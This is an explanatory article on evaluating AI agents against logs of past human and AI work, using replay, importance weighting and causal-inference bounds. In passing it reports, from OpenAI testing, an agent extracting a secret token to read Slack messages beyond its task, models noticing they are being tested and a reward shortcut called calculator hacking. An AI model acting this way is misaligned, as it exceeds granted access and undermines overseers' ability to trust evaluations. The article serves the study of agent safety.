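# Can records of past human work show how an autonomous AI agent will behave?

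## What does it mean to test an agent on work that people have already done?

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by running commands, editing files or sending messages, reading what comes back and choosing its next step. Many organisations that are considering giving work to agents already have long records of people doing the same work. A software firm keeps its incident tickets and every change to its code. An insurer keeps case files with the evidence a claims handler saw and the decision they made, and most large offices can trace who asked for what and who approved it. In *Work Agents*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) count answers, documents, changed business records, approvals and handoffs among the results of digital work, and most of these leave a record. A log is the stored record of one piece of past work. It contains the situation, the actions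 that someone took and, sometimes, the outcome.

Giving an agent tasks that people have already done is an appealing way to test it. The tasks are already written, so they take little work to prepare, and they have the vagueness and clutter of real requests, which invented test questions tend to lack. Asking an agent what it would have done about a past outage also harms no one. In contrast, *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) points out that running each new agent in the real environment is expensive and can have irreversible side effects. Hand-made tests avoid that danger, but *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, reports that they cover too few situations and lean towards difficult ones, and that models sometimes detect that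 they are being tested.

### Policies, trajectories and the two quantities to estimate

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing the next action in each situation. An AI agent follows a policy, and so does a claims handler, even if she could not write it down. The logging policy is the policy of whoever produced the log. If a department produced it, the logging policy is a blend of many people's habits. The target agent is the AI agent whose behavior the tester wants to estimate. A trajectory is the full sequence of observations and actions in one task, and a prefix is the part of a trajectory up to some chosen point. Replay is any test that gives the target agent a task from a log or a prefix of a logged trajectory.

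The general problem goes by the name of off-policy evaluation: estimating how one policy would perform from data that another policy produced. Liu and colleagues give the standard formulation. Write π for a policy and τ for a trajectory. The policy and the environment together make some trajectories likely and others rare. If R(τ) scores how useful the work in τ was, the average usefulness of the policy is

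J(π) = E[R(τ)],

where the average runs over the trajectories that π itself would produce. The rate of harmful actions can take the same form. Let h(τ) equal 1 if the trajectory contains a harmful action and 0 if it does not. Then H(π) = E[h(τ)] is the share of tasks in which the agent does harm. Anyone deciding whether to deploy the agent needs both numbers. An agent that resolves nine tickets in ten looks excellent on average, and the average barely moves if it also wipes a production database once in two thousand tickets.

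The difficulty is that both averages run over the agent's own trajectories, while the log contains other people's.

### Five ways to use one ticket

*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Vispute and Kadam, 2026), a paper by two Oracle engineers, describes an incident ticket in which clients cannot connect to a payments database that runs on a cluster of three machines, or nodes. The investigator first confirms that the database's network name leads to the right addresses. The investigator then checks the listeners, the processes that accept connections on each node, and finds that nodes 1 and 2 are fine but node 3 has no listener. The investigator drops the original plan, reads node 3's status and system logs, and concludes that the node ran out of memory. The remedy is to restart the cluster software there, find out what used up the memory and add an alert. The investigator in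 the paper is an AI agent, but suppose for now that an on-call engineer took the same steps, and that her firm wants to know how a new agent would handle such tickets.

In the easiest test to run, the agent sees the record up to and including the network check, then proposes the next action. The engineer looked at the listeners next, so an agent that proposes the same action scores a match. Nobody runs the proposed command, so the score depends on the engineer's choice rather than on a result. An agent that went straight to node 3's system logs would score zero, even though it might have found the cause sooner.

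In recorded-response replay, the agent works through to the end of the task, and the testing software answers each of its commands with the output stored in the log. Vispute and Kadam call this mock replay and propose it for comparing versions of a model or of its instructions. The new version receives exactly the old tool results, and a report sets its observations, inferences and verdict beside the recorded ones. The agent makes its own diagnosis, which is scored against the engineer's verdict, but that diagnosis is based on evidence from the engineer's commands. If the agent issues a command that the engineer never issued, the log has no output to return.

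Re-execution removes that limit. The firm builds a working copy of the cluster, breaks node 3 in the same way and lets the agent work on it. The agent's actions produce a new outcome, which the firm can check by testing whether clients can connect. A reckless command damages only the copy. This method suits software well because code repositories are easy to copy. Xu and colleagues cite SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades an agent by running tests on the repository it has modified. Vispute and Kadam's "live" mode instead runs the original plan against the systems as they are today. This is useful for checking that a repair has held, but the original fault may no longer be present.

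Reweighting needs many tickets. Suppose that 1,000 of them reached the same point as this one, with the network name in order and clients still cut off. In 800, the engineer checked the listeners next, and 90% of those incidents ended within the hour. In the other 200, the engineer restarted the whole cluster, and 40% of those incidents ended within the hour. Counting an end within the hour as success, the engineers' overall success rate is 80%. Suppose also that the target agent, in the same situation, would check the listeners half the time and restart the cluster half the time. The importance weight of a logged action is its probability under the target agent divided by its probability under the logging policy. Each listener ticket therefore counts 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times, and each restart ticket 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times. The weighted success rate, which is the estimate for the agent, is 65%.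 This estimate uses real outcomes, but they come from the engineers' work, so it depends on the assumption that the rest of each incident would have gone the same way for the agent.

The last method is simulation. A simulator is a program or model that produces the response the environment, or a person, would have given to an action. The agent can request a memory graph of node 2 that no engineer opened, and the simulator will return a plausible one. The simulator also produces the outcome, and simulators vary in how much they rely on real systems. The one in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, is a language model that can also run code in a reconstructed workspace. Liu and colleagues train theirs entirely on logged trajectories, and it predicts the score as well as the responses.

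### Logs that people left and logs that models left

Much of the recent evidence about replay comes from the logs of an earlier AI model. Examples include the Oracle ticket and the study by Williams and colleagues, which used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut off each conversation after one of the user's messages, had a newer model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. In these logs, people were the customers, and an AI model had done the original work.

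Good results on AI logs are closer to a best case than to a typical one for human logs. An AI agent acts only through software, so its log can hold every command and output. Vispute and Kadam describe interceptors, outside the agent's control, that check its account of what it did. An engineer might glance at a dashboard, remember a similar outage and phone a colleague, but write only two lines in the ticket. A developer that has kept the old model can in principle compute how likely it was to take each logged action, which nobody can do for the engineer. Successive models from one developer also tend to behave alike, so a new model will probably depart less from its predecessor's actions than from a person's.

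A log of the old model's work can show whether the new version is better or worse, but only a log of human work provides evidence of how an agent compares with the staff.

### How developers use their own staff's past work

OpenAI's Internal Research Debugging Evaluation consists of 41 real bugs from the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to resolve. It also includes six tasks in which the model has to rediscover misaligned behavior or faulty training environments from real experiments, without a hint about what to look for. The evaluation helps OpenAI judge whether a model has reached the "High" level of AI self-improvement in its Preparedness Framework, the company policy that ties safeguards to dangerous capabilities. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's score of 78.05% was below the indicative threshold for that level. By November, OpenAI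 had decided that the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, meets the High threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

Tests of this sort become outdated quickly. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2, published in December 2025, lists OpenAI PRs, a test named after the pull requests in which programmers propose code changes, and OPQA, a test on research problems. The newer suite leaves out OPQA because OpenAI found on review that some of its problems could not be solved under test conditions. It also leaves out Monorepo-Bench, on which scores were nearing the maximum. The unsolvable problems in OPQA suggest that a problem from real work can become impossible when a tester removes it from its original setting.

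A second OpenAI test uses 54,218 past tasks from the company's own work that it had given to Codex, its coding agent. Earlier models carried out these tasks, so the records are logs of AI work, not human work. For each task, the testers kept the conversation so far fixed and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each produce the next turn with simulated tools. An automated monitor then checked the results. It flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times at severity 3 or above, which covers acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to. In one flagged case, a user had asked for help with duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret token and used it to read Slack messages. OpenAI treats the result as an additional signal about the risk of using Astra inside the company, but warns that it doesn't directly measure safety outside, where the tasks differ.

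Oracle faces the more routine decision of whether to move an incident-investigating agent to a new model or a new set of instructions. Vispute and Kadam plan to run batches of 50 recorded investigations through mock replay and measure how often the new version reaches the original verdict. So far they have reported a preliminary deployment but no replay results.

### Why a precise estimate can be wrong

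Variance measures how much the results would scatter if a test were repeated many times, each time with a fresh draw of tickets. Bias is the gap between the average of those results and the true value. The expected squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, and a larger log reliably reduces only the variance.

The debugging score, 32 bugs out of 41 (78%), could vary a good deal by chance. If the bugs count as independent draws, the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points, so another 41 bugs of the same kind could easily have given 72% or 85%. Chance affects the Codex comparison much less. A count of 34 flags would typically vary by about six in either direction, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between 34 and 73.

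A test can be precise and unbiased without being valid, that is, without measuring what the decision depends on. A firm could establish to within a tenth of a percentage point, with no bias, how often an agent picks the engineer's next command and still not know whether the agent fixes databases. The Codex test has a milder form of this problem, since a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would at work. Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspicion in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI therefore repeated the comparison without the tasks in which either model had voiced suspicion, and Astra still drew about 57% fewer severity-3 flags than Sol. This is reassuring, but the check could not exclude tasks in which a model suspected a test without saying so.

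Bias is the hardest of these faults to detect from within a test, because the scatter of the results doesn't reveal it. Williams and colleagues detected it only because they measured what users had actually received after release. They had forecast 1.7 cases of one misbehavior, a shortcut known as calculator hacking, per 100,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about 35 cases, give or take six, so sampling chance can't explain the error.

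To find the cause, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer again from prefixes in its own traffic, so any remaining gap from the real rate had to come from the test environment. The environment caused most of the error in the worst forecasts. OpenAI had warned in the GPT-5.4 system card that faithful reconstruction is difficult and that user traffic drifts. Williams and colleagues calculate that their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold with a perfect environment. That remaining error comes from using GPT-5.2's conversations to predict the behavior of GPT-5.4, a model from the same series. It doesn't show how large the error would be if an engineer's records were used to predict an agent's behavior.

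## When does a record of past decisions give an unbiased estimate?

The simplest record of human work has one decision and one outcome. For example, a customer asks for a refund, a clerk grants or refuses it, and the firm learns the result weeks later. An agent in the clerk's place would make only one decision per case, so it could not drift away from the recorded events over a series of steps. Statisticians call this setting a contextual bandit.

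Even here, the log records only the outcome of the action the clerk took. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), a paper on the placement of online advertisements, explains when this gap is harmless. To test a new image classifier, a tester runs it on stored pictures, compares its answers with the correct labels, and averages the errors. This works because the tester can compute the error for any answer the classifier might give. A firm can test an agent that sorts incoming mail by department in the same way, since the right department doesn't depend on the agent's answer. It can't test an agent that decides refunds this way, because nobody knows how the refunds that the clerks refused would have turned out.

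Suppose a firm has records of 1,000 refund requests, 500 routine and 500 suspicious. Its clerks refunded 90% of the routine requests and 10% of the suspicious ones. The claim proved genuine in 95% of the routine cases they refunded and 40% of the suspicious ones. The firm is considering an agent that would refund everyone, and wants to know how often its refunds would go to genuine claims. The true answer is 67.5%, the average of 95% and 40%. A tester who uses only the 500 cases in which the clerks did what the agent would do, which is give a refund, gets 89.5%. This estimate is too high because 450 of those 500 cases are routine, and a longer log would not remove the bias.

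### When averaging the agreeing cases works

The tester's method is sound for a different kind of log, one in which the logging policy chose its actions at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) proved in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* that the estimate is then unbiased. Yahoo!, where they worked, highlighted one news story on its front page for each visitor. For some visitors, the site chose the story at random, with equal probabilities, and logged the visitor's characteristics, the story and whether the visitor clicked. To test a new policy, the tester checks which story it would have shown on each logged visit. The tester keeps the visit if the visitor saw that story and discards it otherwise. The estimate of the new policy's click rate is the click rate among the visits kept.

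Suppose there are K stories. Whichever one the policy would pick for a visitor, the random draw matches it with probability 1/K, and this probability is the same for an avid reader and for someone who never clicks. The matching visits are therefore a fair sample of all visits, and each comes with the outcome of the policy's own choice. In symbols, let x be the visitor, a the randomly drawn story, π(x) the policy's choice and r(a) the click that story a would get. Then

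E[r(a) · 1{a = π(x)}] = (1/K) · E[r(π(x))],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the two stories match and 0 if they don't. A share 1/K of the visits match, so dividing by that share leaves E[r(π(x))], the policy's true click rate. The clerks' log fails at this step. A clerk agrees with a refund nine times in ten if the request is routine and one time in ten if it is suspicious, so agreement is itself a sign of an easy case.

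Random logging needs a lot of data. With about 20 stories available at any time, the method throws away 19 visits in 20. Yahoo! had about 40 million logged visits from ten days in November 2009, which left about two million. Li and colleagues compared the estimates with the click rates of a policy that had served other visitors over the same ten days, and the two were very close, both for individual stories and for each day. Visitors in the live group saw the same story repeatedly, which probably made them less likely to click, so the researchers had to count consecutive views of one story as a single visit.

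In a further comparison, the estimates no longer matched the live rates because the live site followed business rules that the log did not contain, such as a rule that a certain story had to appear during certain hours. But on any given day the mismatch was roughly the same for different policies, so the estimates still showed which policy did better. A bias that two policies share distorts a comparison between them much less than it distorts a forecast of how either will perform.

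### Weighting by the inverse probability

No firm would decide all its refunds by drawing lots with equal chances. It doesn't have to, as long as it knows the probability with which each logged action was chosen. The standard correction is to reweight the cases, as in the database example. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting, and Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, write it as

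V̂ = (1/N) · Σᵢ [π_t(aᵢ | xᵢ) / π_l(aᵢ | xᵢ)] · rᵢ.

Here N is the number of logged decisions, and xᵢ, aᵢ and rᵢ are the situation, action and outcome of decision i. The logging policy is π_l, the target agent is π_t, and the fraction is the importance weight. The refund agent always refunds, so π_t is 1 for every refund and 0 for every refusal. Refusals therefore get a weight of 0, each routine refund gets 1/0.9 ≈ 1.11, and each suspicious refund gets 1/0.1 = 10.

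| Requests | Number | Refunded by clerks | Turned out well | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 500 | 450 | 427.5 | 1.11 | 475 |
| Suspicious | 500 | 50 | 20 | 10 | 200 |
| All | 1,000 | 500 | 447.5 | | 675 |

Dividing 675 by 1,000 gives 67.5%, the right answer. To see why, write μ(a, x) for the average outcome of action a in situation x. The clerks take action a with probability π_l(a | x), so the expected contribution of one request is

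Σₐ π_l(a | x) · [π_t(a | x) / π_l(a | x)] · μ(a, x) = Σₐ π_t(a | x) · μ(a, x).

The clerks' probabilities cancel, and what remains is the agent's average outcome in that situation.

However, this estimate is noisier. Fifty suspicious refunds now stand in for 500 requests, so a different outcome in just one of them changes the result by a full percentage point. Using the variance formula that Douglas and colleagues give, the standard error of the 67.5% is about 4.5 points. If the firm let the agent handle 1,000 requests of the same mix, the standard error would be about 1.2 points. The clerks' log would have to be about fourteen times as long to give an equally precise estimate.

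Clerks also don't write down probabilities. The tester calculates the 10% for suspicious requests from 50 refunds in 500 requests, then treats that frequency as the probability that any one suspicious request would get a refund. According to *A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (2023), this is legitimate if no hidden factor affected both the choices and the outcomes, because the logging policy can then be learned from a large enough log.

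### The five conditions

The weighted average is an unbiased estimate of the agent's performance if five things are true.

- The recorded outcome is the one the action would produce again if the agent took it (consistency).
- The record contains everything that influenced both the choice and the outcome (exchangeability, or no unmeasured confounding).
- The clerks had some chance of taking every action the agent might take, in the same situation (coverage, which statisticians also call positivity or overlap).
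- The logged situations are those in which the agent will work.
- The recorded outcome is correct.

*Causal Inference* (2024), a standard textbook, lists consistency, exchangeability and positivity as the conditions for identifying a causal effect. All three matter equally to a firm that wants to act on the estimate.

Consistency fails when one word in the log covers different actions. *Using Propensity Scores for Causal Inference* requires that an action not have "versions" with different effects. If the clerks phoned each customer before refunding and the agent just sends the money, the 40% is the success rate of a procedure the agent won't follow. Consistency also fails when decisions affect one another. Customers will learn that an agent refunds everyone, and more people will file false claims, a reaction that can't appear in a log kept under strict clerks.

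Information missing from the record can bias the estimate without any visible sign. Suppose the clerks refunded only the tenth of suspicious requests whose senders had sounded honest on the phone, and refunding the other nine tenths would have turned out well only 15% of the time. The weighted estimate would still be 67.5%, but the agent's refunds would turn out well in about 56% of cases.

If the situations change, an estimate that was right for last year can be wrong for next year. When suspicious requests rise from 50% to 80% of the total, the agent's success rate falls to 51%. A firm that knows the new mix can correct the estimate by weighting each group's success rate by the group's new share of requests. *A causal inference framework for poststratification* shows that this correction and causal weighting have parallel assumptions, and uses the correction to adjust smoking rates in a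 Korean health study to match the ages and sexes in the census. The correction doesn't work for kinds of requests that never appear in the log.

Errors in the recorded outcomes carry over into the estimate, and large weights magnify them. Suppose that half of the bad suspicious refunds are discovered only after the clerk has recorded them as successes. The record then shows 70% of suspicious refunds turning out well, and the estimate rises to 82.5%.

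A tester who has only the log can't detect most of these failures. *Target trial emulation shows that supported causal effects of religious attendance*, a study of churchgoing and well-being, notes that of consistency, exchangeability and positivity (coverage), only positivity can be checked directly against the data. A quick check is that if coverage holds, the weights should average about 1 over the whole log, counting refusals as 0. They do in the refund log, since 450 × 1.11 + 50 × 10 ≈ 1,000.

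### If the clerks never refund a suspicious request

Suppose instead that the clerks refuse every suspicious request and nothing else changes. The log then contains 450 refunds, all routine. Averaging the agreeing cases gives 95%. Weighting gives 475/1,000 = 47.5%, because the formula counts the missing refunds as failures. The weights average 0.5 instead of 1, which at least reveals the problem. Dividing by the sum of the weights, a common way to make the estimate more stable, gives 95% again, but this is the success rate for routine requests alone.

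Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) showed in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the size of this bias equals the expected outcome of the actions the logging policy never took. For the refund agent, that is 0.5 × 40%, or 20 percentage points, and more data does not reduce it.

A cleverer formula does not help either. Suppose that every suspicious refund would turn out well in one world and none would in another. The clerks never made such a refund, so both worlds produce the same log, and any calculation from that log gives the same answer. Yet the agent's true success rate is 97.5% in the first world and 47.5% in the second. Without further assumptions, the log shows only that the rate lies between those two limits, which economists call Manski bounds.

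Narrowing the range requires an assumption from outside the data. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, assume that the average outcome changes only gradually as the situation changes. Suppose that each request has a fraud score from 0 to 100, that the clerks refund nothing above 50, and that refunds just below that line turn out well 70% of the time. If this success rate can change by at most one point for each point of score, it is between 60% and 80% for requests that score 60, and between 30% and 100% for requests that score 90. The bounds widen as scores get further from those the clerks refunded, but they depend entirely on the assumed rate of change. If organised fraud begins at a score of 55, the success rate could fall faster than assumed, and the log would not show it because it contains no refunds above 50.

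The firm could instead restrict the agent. Sachdeva and colleagues consider forbidding any action that the logging policy never took. If the agent refunds routine requests and passes suspicious ones to a clerk, the log covers what it does, and the firm can evaluate it without extra assumptions. However, this agent does less, and it may miss refunds that the clerks were wrong to refuse.

Coverage can also be too thin to give a useful estimate. If the clerks refunded 1% of suspicious requests, about five cases would carry a weight of 100 each, and the standard error would be about 14 points. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* recommends dropping cases whose weights are too large and reporting bounds for what they might have contributed. This replaces a nearly useless unbiased estimate with a range that a manager can interpret.

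### Randomising a small share of decisions

A firm can create coverage by deciding some requests at random. Suppose 200 of the 500 suspicious requests are for less than €20. The firm refunds one in five of these by lottery, whatever the clerk thinks, and records the probability, 0.2, beside each request that entered the draw. The lottery pays out about 40 refunds and costs less than €800, even if every one is fraudulent. Chance alone picks the winners, so nothing a clerk noticed but didn't write down can influence the choice. The lottery provides coverage and removes confounding among the small requests, but it doesn't correct wrongly recorded outcomes or account for changes in next year's requests.

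If small suspicious refunds also turn out well 40% of the time, the range for the agent's overall success rate narrows from 47.5–97.5% to 55.5–85.5%, before sampling error. The remaining uncertainty comes from the 300 larger suspicious requests. The lottery makes later estimates valid for small requests, but it gives no evidence about the larger ones unless the firm assumes that people who cheat for €15 are like people who cheat for €1,500, which is doubtful.

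In academic peer review, for example, some computer science conferences assign papers to reviewers partly at random, to stop reviewers from arranging to get their friends' papers. Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies*, used the known assignment probabilities to estimate how other ways of assigning papers would have worked. They used data from a workshop with 95 papers and the 2022 AAAI conference, with 8,450, and measured quality by how much expertise the reviewers said they had. They found that matching papers to reviewers' own publications deserved more weight, and that the randomness reduced expertise very little. At AAAI, though, many of the alternatives used pairings that had no chance of occurring under the actual policy, and the assumption-free bounds were too wide to be informative.

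The organisers had also changed some assignments by hand after the draw. Saveski and colleagues left the replacement assignments out of the analysis because no known process had produced them. A refund lottery would have the same problem if clerks could overrule the result.

The accuracy of an estimate depends heavily on which actions the log randomises over. Douglas and colleagues simulated a service with 10,000 items to recommend and a target policy that chose among the best ten. Randomising over the ten items that seemed best in advance gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 observations as randomising over all the items gave from 100,000. A firm that already knows roughly what the agent will do should randomise over those actions. If it knows neither what the agent will do nor which outcomes are likely, giving every action equal probability protects best against the worst case.

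Some companies routinely randomise decisions so that they can use the logs to evaluate new policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Horizon, a platform that sends or withholds each user notification with a probability that a model computes. Estimates from the log determine which new policies get a live test, and a policy that goes live keeps some randomness so that its own log can be used later. *Knowing When to Intervene* (2026) applies the idea to AI agents by randomising interventions during their runs on three benchmarks, then uses the same runs to evaluate several intervention policies.

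### Agents that learn as they go

So far the agent has had a fixed policy, but some agents change as they work, for instance by keeping notes on how earlier cases ended. The agent's choices then determine which outcomes it sees, and those outcomes shape its later choices. A tester can't train such an agent on 70% of the log and test it on the rest, because on the job it would have collected different experience. The Yahoo! method allows for this by showing the agent only the outcomes of matching cases. The estimate is still unbiased, but Li and colleagues show that a single run can be far off. They describe an algorithm that always repeats one action after its first case, and that action is equally likely to be the good one or the bad one. Its average score is 0.5, but every run scores either 0 or 1, however long the log.

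Mandel, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Offline Evaluation of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, developed three evaluators for learning agents. The simplest sorts the logged outcomes into piles, one for each combination of situation and action. Whenever the agent acts, it receives the next unused outcome from the matching pile, and the evaluation stops if that pile is empty. This evaluator doesn't need the logging probabilities, which makes it attractive for records of human decisions, but the recorded situation has to contain everything relevant. With the original refund log, the pile of 50 suspicious refunds would run out after about 100 requests.

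Stopping early can reintroduce bias. Runs in which the agent happens to prefer common actions last longer, so they are overrepresented in any estimate of its later performance. Mandel and colleagues proved that a modified version of another of their evaluators avoids this bias even with a finite log, if the logging probabilities are known. When they tried it on records of 11,550 players of an educational game about fractions, the evaluator typically accepted hardly any of the recorded games unless the tasks were very short.

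## What do records of human work leave out?

The weighted refund estimate was correct because the log marked each request as routine or suspicious. Without that flag, the log shows 500 refunds in 1,000 requests, so every refund seems to have had a probability of one half and gets a weight of 2. The 447.5 good outcomes then count as 895, and the estimate returns to 89.5%, the wrong figure that weighting had corrected. Checking the average weight doesn't reveal the error, because the weights still total 500 × 2 = 1,000 and average 1 over the 1,000 requests.

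### Information that never reaches the file

People act on a lot of information that they don't write down. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of social workers who decide whether to recommend investigating a report of child abuse based partly on what they hear in phone calls. A refund clerk might be influenced by a customer's tone, or by knowing that one courier has been losing parcels all week. Unrecorded information that affects both the decision and the outcome is a hidden confounder.

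If the clerks' unrecorded impressions help them recognize genuine claims, the weighted estimate is too high for an agent that refunds more freely. The estimate is unbiased if those impressions are unrelated to whether a claim is genuine, so logs from perceptive clerks are more misleading than logs from clerks who guess.

The classic measurement of how wrong such estimates can be comes from job training. In the 1970s, a US programme called the National Supported Work Demonstration offered temporary jobs to people with poor prospects and assigned the places by lottery. Among the men, those who got a place later earned about $900 a year more than those who didn't. In *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, Robert LaLonde (1986) compared the participants with men from national surveys instead of with the applicants who lost the lottery, as a researcher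 without an experiment would have to do. The participants earned about $15,600 less than the men in one survey group, and still about $8,000 less after adjusting for age, schooling and race. Many of the standard methods of the time failed to reproduce the result from the lottery.

Later studies gave the methods partial support. Dehejia and Wahba (1999), in *Causal Effects in Nonexperimental Studies*, used a subset of the men with a longer earnings history and compared participants only with survey men who had been about equally likely to take part. Their estimates came within a few hundred dollars of the experimental result for that subset, about $1,800. Smith and Todd (2005) replied in *Does Matching Overcome LaLonde's Critique of Nonexperimental Estimators?* that this success depended heavily on which men and which variables the analysis included. Imbens and Xu (2024), in *LaLonde (1986)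 after Nearly Four Decades*, concluded that modern methods give similar estimates if the groups overlap, but that this agreement doesn't make those estimates valid. They recommend placebo tests, which estimate an "effect" on something that happened before the decision. A firm could check whether refunded and refused customers with the same flag had different outcomes on earlier claims. If they did, the clerks probably knew something that the flag doesn't capture.

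### Outcomes that only one choice reveals

A judge finds out whether a defendant will come back to court only by releasing them before trial, so court records can't show what release would have led to for defendants who were jailed. *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) gave this gap its name. In machine learning, a "label" is a recorded outcome. The refund log has the same gap for every refused claim.

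The gap in the records makes generous agents harder to evaluate than strict ones. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls advising a small-loans company whose officers had decided every application. If an officer had approved a loan that the AI system would have refused, repayment data showed who was right. But there was no repayment data for loans that the system would have approved and the officer had refused.

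Bail courts offer a way round this, because they assign cases to judges more or less at random and some judges release many more people than others. The 2017 paper's method, contraction, uses the fact that a defendant jailed by a strict judge could just as well have come before a lenient one. Suppose the most lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants. The tester knows the outcomes for all 90 and lets the algorithm choose the ten with the highest predicted risk to jail, which leaves 80 released. If a stricter group of judges also releases 80 in 100, the tester can compare the crimes committed by the two released groups, using only outcomes that occurred. The judges may have acted on information missing from the file, but random assignment gives both groups of judges similar defendants to begin with.

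*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) also relied on the quasi-random assignment of cases. In one simulation, an algorithm cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. The reductions held for every category of crime, including violent crime, and were compatible with smaller racial disparities, which matters because judges may care about more than the total number of crimes. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* reports that Ashesh Rambachan, in later work on New York City, estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

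Most offices would struggle to copy the method because difficult incidents go to the senior engineer, so comparing engineers also means comparing kinds of incident. Contraction also cannot work where every decision-maker refuses. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that New Hampshire can deny bail to anyone arrested for murder, which leaves no released defendants of that kind to learn from. They suggest treating the experts as correct wherever they nearly always refuse. That is reasonable for training a cautious model, but a test that makes this assumption cannot show that the experts are wrong in those cases.

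### What several decision-makers can establish

Random assignment to different people also allows a more formal analysis. Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, treat the assignment as an instrument, meaning something that shifts the decision but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose a strict clerk refunds 10 of every 100 suspicious requests and 4 of the 10 prove genuine. A lenient clerk, who gets requests at random from the same pile, refunds 30 and finds 8 genuine. The lenient clerk's 20 extra refunds brought in 4 extra genuine claims, which is 20%. In symbols, with D = 1 for a refund, Y = 1 for a genuine claim and Z for the clerk, the estimated share of genuine claims among all suspicious requests is

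Cov(DY, Z) / Cov(D, Z) = (0.08 − 0.04) / (0.30 − 0.10) = 20%.

The formula is exact only if the extra requests that the lenient clerk refunds are as likely to be genuine as suspicious requests in general. Chen and colleagues consider conditions of this sort too strong for most uses. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* has a worked example in which a difference in accuracy looks like a difference in strictness. One judge finds 59% of people liable and another 51%, so the first looks stricter. But the first finds 5% of careful people and 95% of negligent people liable, while the second finds 45% and 55% liable, so the first is more accurate. A clerk who refunds more than a colleague may likewise be better at recognising honest customers, which would violate the condition.

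Without the strong condition, the two clerks' records still put bounds on the share of suspicious requests that are genuine. At least 8 in 100 are genuine, because the lenient clerk found that many, and at least 22 are not, so the true share is between 8% and 78%. The strict clerk's records alone would put it between 4% and 94%.

Without random assignment, a firm can only estimate a range for the agent's success rate, and the width of that range depends on how often the agent would accept a case that a person refused. D'Amour explains this result, which comes from a 2025 paper on bail by Ben-Michael and colleagues. In the refund log, the agent would accept all 500 requests that the clerks refused. If the clerks could have based their decisions on any information, the agent's success rate could be anywhere from 44.75% to 94.75%. If it overruled the clerks on only 50 requests, the range would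 be five percentage points wide.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show that a randomised trial can measure exactly whether people decide better with an AI system's advice than without it, even though refused cases have no outcomes. Randomisation gives both groups of cases the same share of bad risks, apart from chance, so that unknown share cancels when the tester subtracts one group's error rate from the other's. This works only if the outcome depends on the decision itself and not on how someone reached it.

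When the decision-maker saw more than the record shows, a firm may still learn that one policy is better than another, without learning how good either is. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) studies the trade-off between accuracy and fairness across two groups of people. With coverage and no unmeasured confounding, the data determine the trade-off exactly. If selection could depend on anything, the data give only a range, at least for the measures of accuracy and fairness the paper uses. The data are still sometimes enough to prove that the current rule is inferior, and the paper then constructs a replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes were.

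Hidden factors are harder to account for in tasks with many steps. *Sharp Causal Bounds for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2026) derives the tightest possible bounds on the effects of a series of decisions, but only if each hidden factor acts within a single step. An engineer's private knowledge of a database affects every step of responding to an incident, so the bounds don't apply in that case.

Some fields ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, studied 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest long enough to be admitted to hospital. For 1,429 of them, nobody can know whether they would have recovered with continued treatment, mostly because doctors had limited life support or another fatal event had intervened. Three to five experts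 estimated each of these patients' chances. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave noticeably different probabilities for the others, so a test on known outcomes alone would have missed the difference. The experts' estimates can expose such a disagreement but can't settle which model is right, because experts who share the pessimism of the doctors who stopped treatment would give low estimates too.

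### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Worst-case ranges allow for hidden factors but are often too wide to use, while an exact estimate assumes that nothing is hidden. Sensitivity analysis is a middle option that calculates how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. In an early example from 1959, Cornfield and colleagues argued that if smokers had nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and some hidden trait rather than smoking was the cause, that trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody could name a plausible trait that differed that much between the two groups.

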